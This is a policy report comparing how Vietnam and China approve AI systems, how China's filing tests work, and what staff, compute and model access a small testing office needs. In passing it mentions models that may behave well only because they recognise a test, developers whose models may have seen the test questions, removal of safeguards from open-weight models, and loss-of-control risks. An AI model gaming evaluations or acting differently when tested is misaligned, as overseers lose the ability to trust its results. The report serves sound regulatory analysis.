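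Firms with systems in use before March 2026 had to submit a notice and a transition plan through the portal by the end of June, according to Viet An Law. On 5 June the state still hadn't launched the portal, and Tilleke & Gibbins knew of no formal alternative.

On 27 February, before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association called for an 18-month moratorium (CCIA, 2026). The association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, argued that the implementing rules were unfinished, that companies needed time to comply, and that Vietnam had to build up its capacity for conformity assessment.

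An 18-month moratorium from 1 March 2026 would have ended on 1 September 2027, which was already the deadline for existing systems in healthcare, education and finance, so it would have mattered mainly for other sectors and for new products. In May the five American business groups asked for 18 to 24 months for new systems. Decision 33 gave new listed systems six and a half months at most.

The shortage of certifiers is the best reason for delay, because a provider can't obtain a certificate that nobody can issue. The government would have to keep the product off the market or let it through without the required check. If it recognised certifiers hastily, it might choose bodies that can review documents but can't test AI. Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* reports that some local firms fear slower launches and heavy paperwork, although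 one Vietnamese observer it quotes thinks the law offers small firms a lot of support.

CCIA also warned that uncertainty could deter companies from entering the market. This is plausible, but the association represents companies that would bear the cost of the rules, and its statement includes no estimate of the effect.

Delay can harm the people these systems are used on. A badly designed benefits system can wrongly cut off a family's support while the government waits for standards. The shortage of certifiers is also no reason for the other 40 kinds of system to wait, since their providers may assess themselves. Those providers can keep logs, check their data and write down the risks without an outside body, though clearer methods would help.

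In *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, Kashyap (2026) accepts that a delay can be reasonable, noting that the European Union postponed some duties because its technical standards weren't ready. But Kashyap argues that banks and hospitals should still have to obtain suppliers' test documents during the delay, and that someone other than the seller should check a system before it decides who gets a loan or who waits for care.

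Vietnam could also postpone the outside certificates and keep the other deadlines. That alone would exempt the systems the government thought most needed an outside check, but the government could require a person to approve each of their decisions until a certifier is available. For example, an official would confirm every benefit cut, and a clinician would confirm each adjustment a treatment robot makes.

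## How does China approve so many AI services?

China can approve so many AI services mainly because it leaves most of the testing to developers and lets one approved model support any number of applications. Officials also try the service before launch, mostly to see whether it produces content the state prohibits. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

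China also has far more technical capacity than the other states in this comparison. About 40 organisations drafted its safety standard for filing AI services, including DeepSeek, Huawei's cloud business, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list appears in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

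### One model, many applications

Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, requires filing for public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) also lists coding assistants, translation tools and AI functions in cars. The company that published the guide sells help with filing, so it has a reason to make the process look demanding.

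The rule generally doesn't cover internal research or tools that only a company's own employees use. The boundary isn't firm, though. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and heard that officials sometimes include products meant only for business customers.

A service that falls under the rule goes through either filing or registration. Filing covers the model and ends with the national regulator. Registration, which a local office handles, covers an application that directly calls an already filed model.

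| Product | Usual route |
|---|---|
| A company's own model, offered to the public | Filing |
| Another developer's model, after the company has changed its trained parameters | Filing |
| An application that calls a filed model over the internet | Registration |
| The same application with its own instructions, or documents for the model to search | Usually registration |
| An application that calls an overseas model nobody has filed in China | Registration generally unavailable |

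Sources disagree about whether a company that installs an unmodified open-weight model on its own servers needs a full filing. Sabio says it does. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, groups such installations with applications that call a model remotely. The regulator's notice allows registration for applications that call a filed model through an interface "or other means", which could be read either way. A bank that wants to keep customer data in its own building would need to ask the regulator's local office which process applies.

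This two-route design avoids the repeated assessments that Vietnam's law may require when several banks build on the same model. In China, each bank would only register its application, and the model's developer would be responsible for the model.

Many companies also go through an older procedure called algorithm filing, which China introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms and then extended to synthetic media. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this filing is largely a formality.

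### What the filing standard measures

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups and specifies how many test questions the developer should write for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
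| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the developer chooses where to put the other 870. It must also update the bank at least once a month.

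The developer writes two more banks of questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second bank covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Without that bank, a developer could make a model safe by having it refuse anything political.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
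| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | | 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | | 10% of the data of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |

The standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's raw output, before any filtering, and so permits 100 bad answers in 1,000. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week, so users should see fewer bad answers than testers do.

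The sample is also large enough to detect most models that fall slightly short of 90%. A model that answers 88% of the questions in the bank safely would reach 90% on a random sample of 1,000 less than 3% of the time.

A more serious weakness is that the pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined. Suppose a developer writes only the minimum 20 questions on harm to people's physical or mental health. A random half of the 2,000-question bank would include about ten of them. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all ten would lose one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. It might also pass the refusal test, because the questions for that test only have to cover the first two groups of risks. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, though the developer would need more questions per risk to get a reliable score.

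The developer also writes the test questions for its own model. The standard suggests training a model against a bank of risky questions and then retesting it as one way to make it safer. It does not require those questions to be different from the ones in the filing test, so a high score may partly mean that the model has seen the questions before.

Much of the rest of the assessment is a review of records. The assessor checks, for example, that the developer trained the people who label its data, looked for backdoors in the model and kept licences for the datasets it used. These checks can expose a careless developer but reveal little about how the model behaves. According to CSET's introduction, it is also unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

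### Who runs the tests?

The developer, or a contractor it hires, first runs the full set of tests and writes a safety self-assessment. The developer submits this with its user agreement, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions, normally to the regulator's office in the province where the company is registered. It also gives officials accounts on the working service.

Officials then test the service themselves or pay someone else to do so. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the regulator had outsourced tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise couldn't identify the agencies. If the results are poor, the developer adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

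The regulator doesn't publish what it tests, so outsiders can't say exactly which of the developer's tests it repeats. Officials using the accounts have black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs. They can question the service and check for the required labels and complaint channels, but they can't draw 4,000 items from the training data. For the training-data results, the regulator probably relies on the developer's word and whatever records it supplies. Officials also seem to compare the file with the product, because Sabio lists mismatches between the two as a common cause of delay.

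It is also unclear how provincial offices and the central government divide the work. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward the documents to the central government. Both may be true, in different provinces. Provincial offices also coach applicants, and Beijing's municipal office offers one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The central government completes the filing of models and publishes the national list.

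The approval process covers later versions of a model rather loosely. Under the standard, developers are supposed to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and Sabio says they must also report changes to the filed information. But the regulator's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings and only one change to an existing one. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry, and that the registry generally does not show updates. People may therefore be using a version that only its developer has tested.

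The state makes up for some of this after launch. Applications must display the name of the model and their filing or registration number, so a missing number is easy to spot. App stores are another checkpoint. Apple now has a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 newsletter. Missing filings were only one of the campaign's targets, so the figure doesn't show how many products had skipped the process.

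### Is it registration or a licence?

Bit Wise cites two well-known scholars of Chinese AI policy who describe the procedure in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms merely register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators made registration work more like licensing by withholding acceptance "until they felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models".

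The legal text supports Zhang. Article 17 requires developers of generative AI to follow the filing procedure in the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms. Under those rules, a company has ten working days after starting its service to file, so it doesn't need permission to launch.

But the regulator's practice supports Sheehan's account, at least for models. Bit Wise's lawyers described a second, much harder procedure that the regulator built alongside the old one, with test accounts and repeated rounds of correction before launch. One of them said practice differs from the written rules because "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later". Sheehan and Zhang may also have been describing different procedures, since Zhang's account fits the older algorithm filing quite well.

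The number of approvals doesn't show how strict China's review is, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. Applicants can always adjust a model and try again, so a company that spends a year doing this is never counted as a refusal. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate by the news outlet 36Kr that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed filing. That doesn't necessarily mean the review is strict, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them.

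Better evidence would come from companies that submitted a complete file and launched without waiting for an answer. Zhang would be right if officials left them alone, and Sheehan would be right if officials took their services down solely for launching early. Records of the changes officials required would also help, since a regulator that regularly demands new training before accepting a model is doing more than listing it.

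Based on public information, model filing is an approval requirement. A company receives its filing number only at the end of the process, and a live service has to display that number, so a company that never gets a reply can't comply. By the same reasoning, application registration is also a form of approval, though a light one. Sabio says local offices don't grant it automatically.

Chinese lawmakers could end the ambiguity by writing a licensing requirement into law. A model law drafted under the leadership of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes one for high-risk AI activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, but it is an academic proposal with no legal effect.

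### Dangerous capabilities are mostly outside the tests

The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or AI that escapes human control. The tests would still catch some dangerous answers. For example, instructions for a bomb might count as promoting terrorism or fall under the catch-all entry for content that other laws prohibit.

A model that refuses to explain an attack may still be able to carry one out. To find out, a tester would try to get the model's best performance, perhaps by giving it software tools and a practice network to break into. The filing standard has no test of this kind. Its security provisions mostly protect the model from attackers, through checks for backdoors and monitoring for malicious inputs.

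Observers of Chinese policy read the standard similarly. The newsletter AI Safety in China wrote that China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms rather than emerging risks from frontier models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes from a Shanghai AI conference, reports that contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. Developers there generally treated safety as compliance, which suggests that they won't test much beyond what the standard requires.

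A chatbot filed in China is probably less likely than an unfiled one to produce banned political content or pornography, but there is little reason to think it is less able to help a hacker.

China has people who could run harder tests. Graylin and colleagues describe the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator. It trains large models itself and maintains OpenCompass, a testing platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But this work doesn't seem to be linked to approval. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand a company's model before launch, or that its findings automatically affect the regulator's decision. The laboratory would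 also be judging competitors to its own models.

The filing standard may eventually cover risks such as loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a safety framework that the Chinese standards committee TC260 published that September. A year later, the preface to its successor, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), warned of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. TC260 also proposed the filing standard, so it is well placed to add these risks to the standard's list. China has also begun to build a national safety benchmark for models, though Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, mentions data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns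 behind it.

### What could a smaller state copy?

The easiest part of China's system to copy is the division between models and applications. A small authority could review a popular model once, then ask each bank or hospital that uses it for a much shorter filing. It could also publish a list of approved services and require each one to display its approval number, so that customers and app stores can help spot unapproved services.

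A smaller state could copy the output tests too. The method is publicly available in English and requires no access to a model's internals. If a marker takes three minutes per answer, marking 1,000 answers takes about 50 hours. Officials could write the questions in the national language. They could also improve on China's published method by keeping several hundred questions secret and setting a separate pass mark for each serious risk.

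A middle-income state should write its own list of risks. The first group on China's list covers risks to the political system, so a government that adopted the list unchanged would get a censorship tool along with a safety test. A health ministry would learn more from test questions about drug doses than from political ones.

The training-data checks would be much harder to copy, because they depend on developers who keep records and hand them over. China can insist on this partly because it has strong models of its own. Sabio advises foreign companies to run their Chinese products through a local entity on a model that has already completed filing, since a full filing for an overseas model may need extensive help from its developer. Kazakhstan or Vietnam can't so easily direct their banks to a domestic model. With open-weight models, officials could run the output tests on their own copy,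 but the weights don't come with the training data.

Besides the right to launch, a filing can bring Chinese companies money. Qian found dozens of cities offering one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area offers to pay up to half of what an organisation spends on AI model services, but only if the model has completed filing with the central regulator, according to its guide to "model vouchers", *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026). Most poorer states could not afford such sums, but they could get some of the same effect by having ministries buy only accepted services.

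A smaller state also could not quickly assemble China's network of provincial offices, testing contractors and engineers who know how the models work. Even with these, China's regulator had trouble keeping up in 2024. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was considering limiting the full review to a smaller group of high-risk models. A state with only a few testers would probably have to start with that limit.

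## What staff, money, compute and model access does testing take?

A small office could probably test ten models a year for about $1.3 million, with nearly four-fifths of that going to staff. It could rent the computing for ordinary tests fairly cheaply. Skilled testers are harder to get, and testing closed models also requires access that only the developer can give.

### What existing institutes spend

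The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or at most £660,000 per technical employee. That budget also covers policy and operations teams. The institute tests leading models before and after release, researches ways to make them safer and funds outside researchers. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, apparently in addition to its budget.

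The institute informs governments but doesn't approve or refuse models, so an approval authority built on the same plan would also need staff to process applications, write decisions and defend them on appeal.

The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. The think tank IFP puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) presents a request to raise the centre's base funding from $11 million to $28 million. The increase would pay for testing commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing Chinese models.

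| Institute or plan | Money per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million | Current funding |
| US centre, 2026 | About $15 million | Appropriation plus a temporary loan |
| US centre, 2027 | $28 million | Budget request |
| US centre, limited version | $26 million | IFP's estimate |
| US centre, all assigned tasks | $84 million | IFP's estimate |

IFP is campaigning for a bigger centre, so its figure of $84 million may be high, though IFP says it is comparable to those of peer organisations.

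More money wouldn't solve all of the US centre's problems. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

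For a more typical institute, *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives an average budget of $10 million and a staff of a few dozen, but cites no source. The average is hard to reconcile with the UK's budget. Across the eleven members the paper counts in the international network of institutes, it implies a total of $110 million. The UK's £66 million is worth more than $80 million and the US centre has about $15 million, which would leave about $15 million for the other nine members combined. The $10 million figure is probably better read as a rough guide to the smaller institutes.

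*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes what some of the smaller institutes can do. Singapore's institute runs models on its own testing platform, Moonshot, and Korea's has run its own variations on shared tests. Kenya's has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing.

The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* lists India and Brazil among the countries with existing or upcoming AI safety institutes. The centre, based at a law university in Delhi, warns that institutes in poorer states can't simply copy the existing ones, because they may have less money and they face local risks such as low digital literacy.

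India and Brazil both have money for AI. India's national AI mission has about $1.25 billion, so a $10 million institute would take less than 1% of it in its first year. Brazil's plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than 0.5% of this, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance. That amount has to cover everything from policy work to enforcement over the whole plan.

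A state should also think about what it wants an institute to test. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the current institutes study the dangers of frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and have no mandate to examine systems already in use. Vietnam's certificates cover benefits decisions and treatment robots. If Vietnam copied the UK institute, it would have few of the specialists needed to test either.

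### How ready are 24 countries?

The widest comparison of testing capacity is in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference. It covers 13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer countries. It includes Vietnam, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, but not Kenya, Kazakhstan or Malaysia.

Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the best) to D on each indicator. They counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They didn't combine the tiers into a score or rank the countries.

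Fewer than 40% of the countries (at most nine) reached the top two tiers for red-teaming and system-level testing. About a fifth did so for control over deployment, which includes approval rules and the power to suspend a product, compared with about two-thirds for setting technical standards. Qiao and colleagues think that safety research and red-teaming lag because they depend more directly on specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment.

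High-income countries were well ahead overall. The upper-middle-income and poorer groups were at a similar level, although the poorer group was weaker in technical safety and testing.

The assessment gives little information about how much testing a state can do. A safety institute with three employees gets the same "yes" as one with a hundred, and a public budget of any size counts. A country can also reach the second-highest tier for red-teaming when its companies or universities publish the right kinds of test results, even if no official could repeat the tests.

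The deployment indicator is more demanding. An approval rule alone earns only tier C. To reach the top two tiers, a country needs a record of an authority suspending, withdrawing or restricting a product. Vietnam's new law would therefore not be enough to qualify, which seems right.

The evidence has other limits. When researchers found no document, they recorded a "no", so a secretive government may look weaker than it is. The poorer group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and Ethiopia is a low-income country. Three countries and four technical indicators give only 12 results, so changing one moves the group's figures by about eight percentage points. The report also has a possible conflict of interest, because it assesses China while Zeng belongs to a Beijing institute that does AI safety work, and Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei were among the contributors.

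### The people an office needs

The first skill is choosing what to measure. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a Latin American government's model for finding children at risk. The model's headline score was 0.94 out of 1, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family above a randomly chosen child who wasn't. That is high, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the list caseworkers get, which contains the 5% of children with the highest risk scores.

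At that cut-off, the model flagged 73% of the children who were later separated. About three in 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children the model would flag 219 of the 300 who were. It would flag 5,000 children in total, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct by this measure. An official who didn't know to ask about the cut-off could easily have approved the model on its headline score.

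An office also needs engineers to build and run the tests. A modern model can use software tools and work through a long task, and its performance depends heavily on how the tester sets it up, so the engineers have to try several set-ups to find out what it can do. Someone also has to read the record of its work, which can run to hundreds of pages, because the model may have failed due to a badly written question or succeeded by brute force.

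Testing for hacking ability takes security specialists who can build a realistic practice network. The UK institute has a team for this, and also employs programme managers to keep its research moving. Biology and chemistry need different experts, and even the US centre doesn't plan to have all of them in-house. IFP expects it to develop such tests with other agencies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the centre also partnered with Scale, a private company, which produced a benchmark of chemistry risks. A small state could use such a benchmark, but it would still need someone who understood the results.

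Testing in local languages also requires people, because automated scoring is unreliable. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 international test, the software's scores differed from those of human reviewers on over 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. In a later test of AI agents, the disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring, and was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

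Errors of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose the software mislabels 15% of answers, safe and unsafe alike. A model that answers safely 95% of the time would appear to do so only 81.5% of the time and would fail China's 90% pass mark. An office could lower its pass mark to compensate, but it would first need human markers to measure the error rate in its own language.

### Why pay matters

People who can build these tests can also work for AI companies, often without leaving the country, so governments have had to make exceptions to their pay rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, offers £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 of this is the ordinary civil-service salary and the rest is a "technical allowance". Across the grades, total pay is about 1.6 to 2 times the normal base salary.

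The United States has more trouble matching industry pay. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the ceiling on federal pay at around $250,000, which it calls a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI talent. The institute is an advocacy group arguing for reform, but the UK's allowances suggest that the pay gap is real.

A middle-income government probably has to pay its testing staff well above its civil-service scale. Otherwise the testing office may train people for two years and then lose them, along with their knowledge of its unpublished test questions, to the companies it tests. The government doesn't have to match Californian salaries, since living costs are lower and some people want to work in their home country or in public service.

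### What can each kind of access show?

An office can test a model in three main ways. It can query a model that the developer hosts, as any paying customer does. It can download an open-weight model and run its own copy. Or it can study a model's internal workings, which for a closed model requires the developer's permission.

| Access | What the tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
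| Calling a hosted model | Ask questions, score answers, give the model tools and tasks | Training data, internal workings, changes the developer makes without notice |
| Running an open-weight model | All of the above in private, on a copy that doesn't change, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards come off | Usually the training data and the developer's own test results |
| White-box testing | Trace what happens inside the model as it answers, and search more efficiently for inputs that defeat its safeguards | How people will use the product, and the meaning of much of the internal activity |

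A testing office only needs to query a hosted model to find out whether a bank's assistant misstates interest rates in the national language. If it does so through the bank's own product, it also tests the version that customers will get. But the developer can see the questions and end the tests. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, so the office needs a contract or a law that protects its testers.

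With an open-weight model, the office can keep its questions secret and repeat a test exactly. Removing the safeguards is also useful, because a criminal could do the same. But the results may not apply to a company's product, because the company may have retrained the model or added a filter.

Having the weights also makes white-box testing possible, but testers still need the skills to do it. Adan and colleagues cite a study of cultural bias in medical models by a team from Georgia Tech and Google Research, which examined the models' internal workings as well as their answers. The team used information about herbal remedies from ten African countries, but its paper lists no author from an African institution.

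Researchers disagree about how much a tester can learn without this access. Adan and colleagues, citing earlier work on audits, say black-box access is not enough to rigorously evaluate many safety-critical properties. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the black box "largely a myth", because their audits mostly needed information about what happened to the people a system was used on.

The model access a test needs depends largely on the product. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse, using 2,874 hospital records from its developer. When the system raised an alert for a patient aged 18 to 39, it was right 67.9% of the time for men and 39.3% of the time for women. Eticas didn't need to look inside the model to find this difference. The same method would be a poor way to find out whether a general-purpose model behaves well only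 because it recognises a test.

Records of this kind exist only once people have used a system. An authority deciding on a new product would have to get them from a supervised trial or from a hospital abroad with similar patients.

Money doesn't guarantee this access. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but couldn't finish because it was denied access. According to IFP, even the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

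### What does the computing cost?

The cost varies enormously with the test. The UK institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to break into the institute's hardest simulated company network. An office could afford hundreds of such runs, but the $168 doesn't include the work of building the network. The institute also ran the test with the model's safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't usually arrange.

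Other tests cost far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of roughly $17,000 to $50,000 to run one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In one series of results, the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, which cost $26,098, and 17.5% at the "low" setting, which cost $38,166. An office that chose the low setting to save money would have spent about 46% more and badly underestimated the model.

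Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, to study how much recorded speech a model needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost $60. The study wasn't a safety test, but it shows that useful work on a local language can take very little computing.

Sunbird paid for its GPUs with a foundation grant. Other African projects in the study by Adan and colleagues relied more on free credits from technology companies:

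| Project | What it did | Where the computing came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Trained a small language model and tested it on six tasks | Eight GPUs on free Microsoft credits |
| AfroBench | Tested models in 64 African languages | Google and OpenAI credits |
| IrokoBench | Translated three sets of test questions into 17 African languages | Five short-term sources of credits and grants |
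| Uhura | Tested models' science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages | Free OpenAI credits |
| SAfriSenti | Tested how well models read the mood of tweets in five languages | University computers and paid cloud services |

None of the credit programmes renews automatically, so a team has to apply again, and the company can refuse. The commercial programmes don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. To test the next model, a benchmarking project would need computing beyond the project itself, but none of the five that Adan and colleagues examined, including Sunbird's, documents having any.

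A regulator should pay for its own account rather than use credits from the company whose model it is testing. AfroBench has a smaller version that costs less to run, and a regulator could make a similar version of its own tests for routine checks.

Testing in a local language tends to cost more than the same test in English. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for each unit of useful output. Developers also price their services in dollars, so a midyear fall in the local currency can sharply reduce how much testing a budget covers.

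### A yearly budget for ten models

Suppose an office tests six hosted models and four open-weight ones in a year. The budget below rests on these assumptions, of which the salaries are the least certain:

- Eight technical staff earn $60,000 each. A manager, a lawyer, a language coordinator and an administrator earn $25,000 each.
- Each employee costs the office 1.8 times their salary once it has paid for offices, benefits and support. IFP uses this ratio for the US centre.
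- Outside specialists add 10% to the staff bill, also IFP's ratio.
- Two people mark each of 2,000 answers per model, at three minutes an answer and $10 an hour.
- Each hosted model gets 50 long tasks at $168 each and $1,000 worth of ordinary questions.
- Each open-weight model takes 2,000 GPU-hours at $3.
- Trial runs and repeats double the computing bill.

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $1,044,000 | 78.5% |
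| Computing | $160,800 | 12.1% |
| Outside specialists | $104,400 | 7.9% |
| Marking answers | $20,000 | 1.5% |
| **Total** | **$1,329,200** | **100%** |

The office would spend about $133,000 per model. If its technical staff work 44 weeks a year and spend half their time building and repairing tests, they have 17 to 18 person-weeks for each model. That is enough to seriously examine how the model behaves in one or two settings, but not for white-box research, a biology laboratory or a cyber range as hard as the UK's.

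Staff remain the largest item under quite different assumptions:

| Change | Total | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 million | 79% | 12% |
| Technical staff cost $350,000 each, as in IFP's US estimate | $3.46 million | 86% | 5% |
| Technical salaries are only $20,000 | $0.70 million | 67% | 23% |
| Every model also takes a $26,000 benchmark | $1.59 million | 66% | 26% |
| Low salaries and the $26,000 benchmark | $0.96 million | 49% | 44% |

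In the last row, computing costs almost as much as staff, but an office paying salaries of $20,000 might struggle to find anyone able to run an expensive benchmark properly. At the original salaries, computing would cost more than staff only if every model took four benchmarks at $26,000 each.

IFP's estimate for the US centre also has a low figure for computing, at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. In the budget above, computing is about 15% of the staff bill. But IFP chose the 8% as a planning assumption, so it doesn't independently confirm that computing is cheap.

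A one-year budget also doesn't show the cost of getting started. In the first year, the office would have few tests of its own and would probably finish testing fewer than ten models. Later it could reuse much of the work, but it would have to replace leaked questions and make tests harder as models improve.

### Is computing the main barrier?

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) call infrastructure the first barrier to AI governance, ahead of law. They count about 260 data centres in Africa and 4,438 in the United States. They apply their argument to a country's ability to train, deploy and regulate AI, and it is surely correct for training frontier models. But a regulator needs far less computing power and can rent it from abroad, so a country's number of data centres is a poor guide to whether it can test AI.

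Some evidence supports their view. Public records show no dedicated computing at Kenya's institute, and Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. But many of those specialists presumably want to build models, which takes much more computing than asking an existing model several thousand questions.

In one of the African cases, the hospitals faced obstacles to testing that more hardware would not have removed. A team in Barcelona tested whether a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans would work in five African countries. Hospitals there supplied scans from 120 patients, and the team trained the model in Spain on a single consumer graphics card. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African hospitals lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to run the evaluation themselves.

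Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the root problem is funding. They argue that skills develop once someone requires evaluations and pays for them, and they point to Eticas's own record of audits and assessments, which small teams completed on modest budgets. They give no costs, though, and Eticas does this kind of work, so it would benefit if funders followed their advice. Its staff had also learned the job on several hundred earlier projects, an advantage a new office in Hanoi or Nairobi wouldn't have.

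They argue that nobody in these countries has both a duty to check AI systems and the money to do it. An approval law can create the duty quickly, but if the government doesn't also fund the testing, the authority will have to decide using whatever evidence applicants send it.

Computing can become the main constraint for an office that wants to do more ambitious testing. Running the largest open-weight models, repeating long tasks hundreds of times or retraining a model to remove its safeguards can quickly use up a small budget. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, which suggests that frontier research needs a lot of computing capacity but doesn't show how much the institute uses.

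Extra money would usually do the ten-model office more good if spent on staff. With another $300,000, the office could hire two more technical employees and have some left over, or buy almost 1,800 more runs of a test like the UK's. If the record of each run took two hours to read, reading them all would take one person about two years.

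## Can a regulator rely on developers' own test results?

A regulator can rely on a developer's results if the regulator can rerun the tests and the developer would lose more than it gained by reporting falsely. In a small market, the penalty for false reporting is often too weak, because a foreign developer can leave rather than pay a large fine. Local banks and hospitals can't leave so easily, so a regulator may learn more by making them test the products they buy.

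Developers' results are tempting for an office that can test only ten models a year. When METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the developer, Anthropic, supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). A small office couldn't run nearly that many.

### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which gives the model's test results and known faults. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue from tests and company practices that the chance of catastrophic harm is acceptably low. A regulator may receive a shorter summary written for the application, as in China, where developers write their own test questions.

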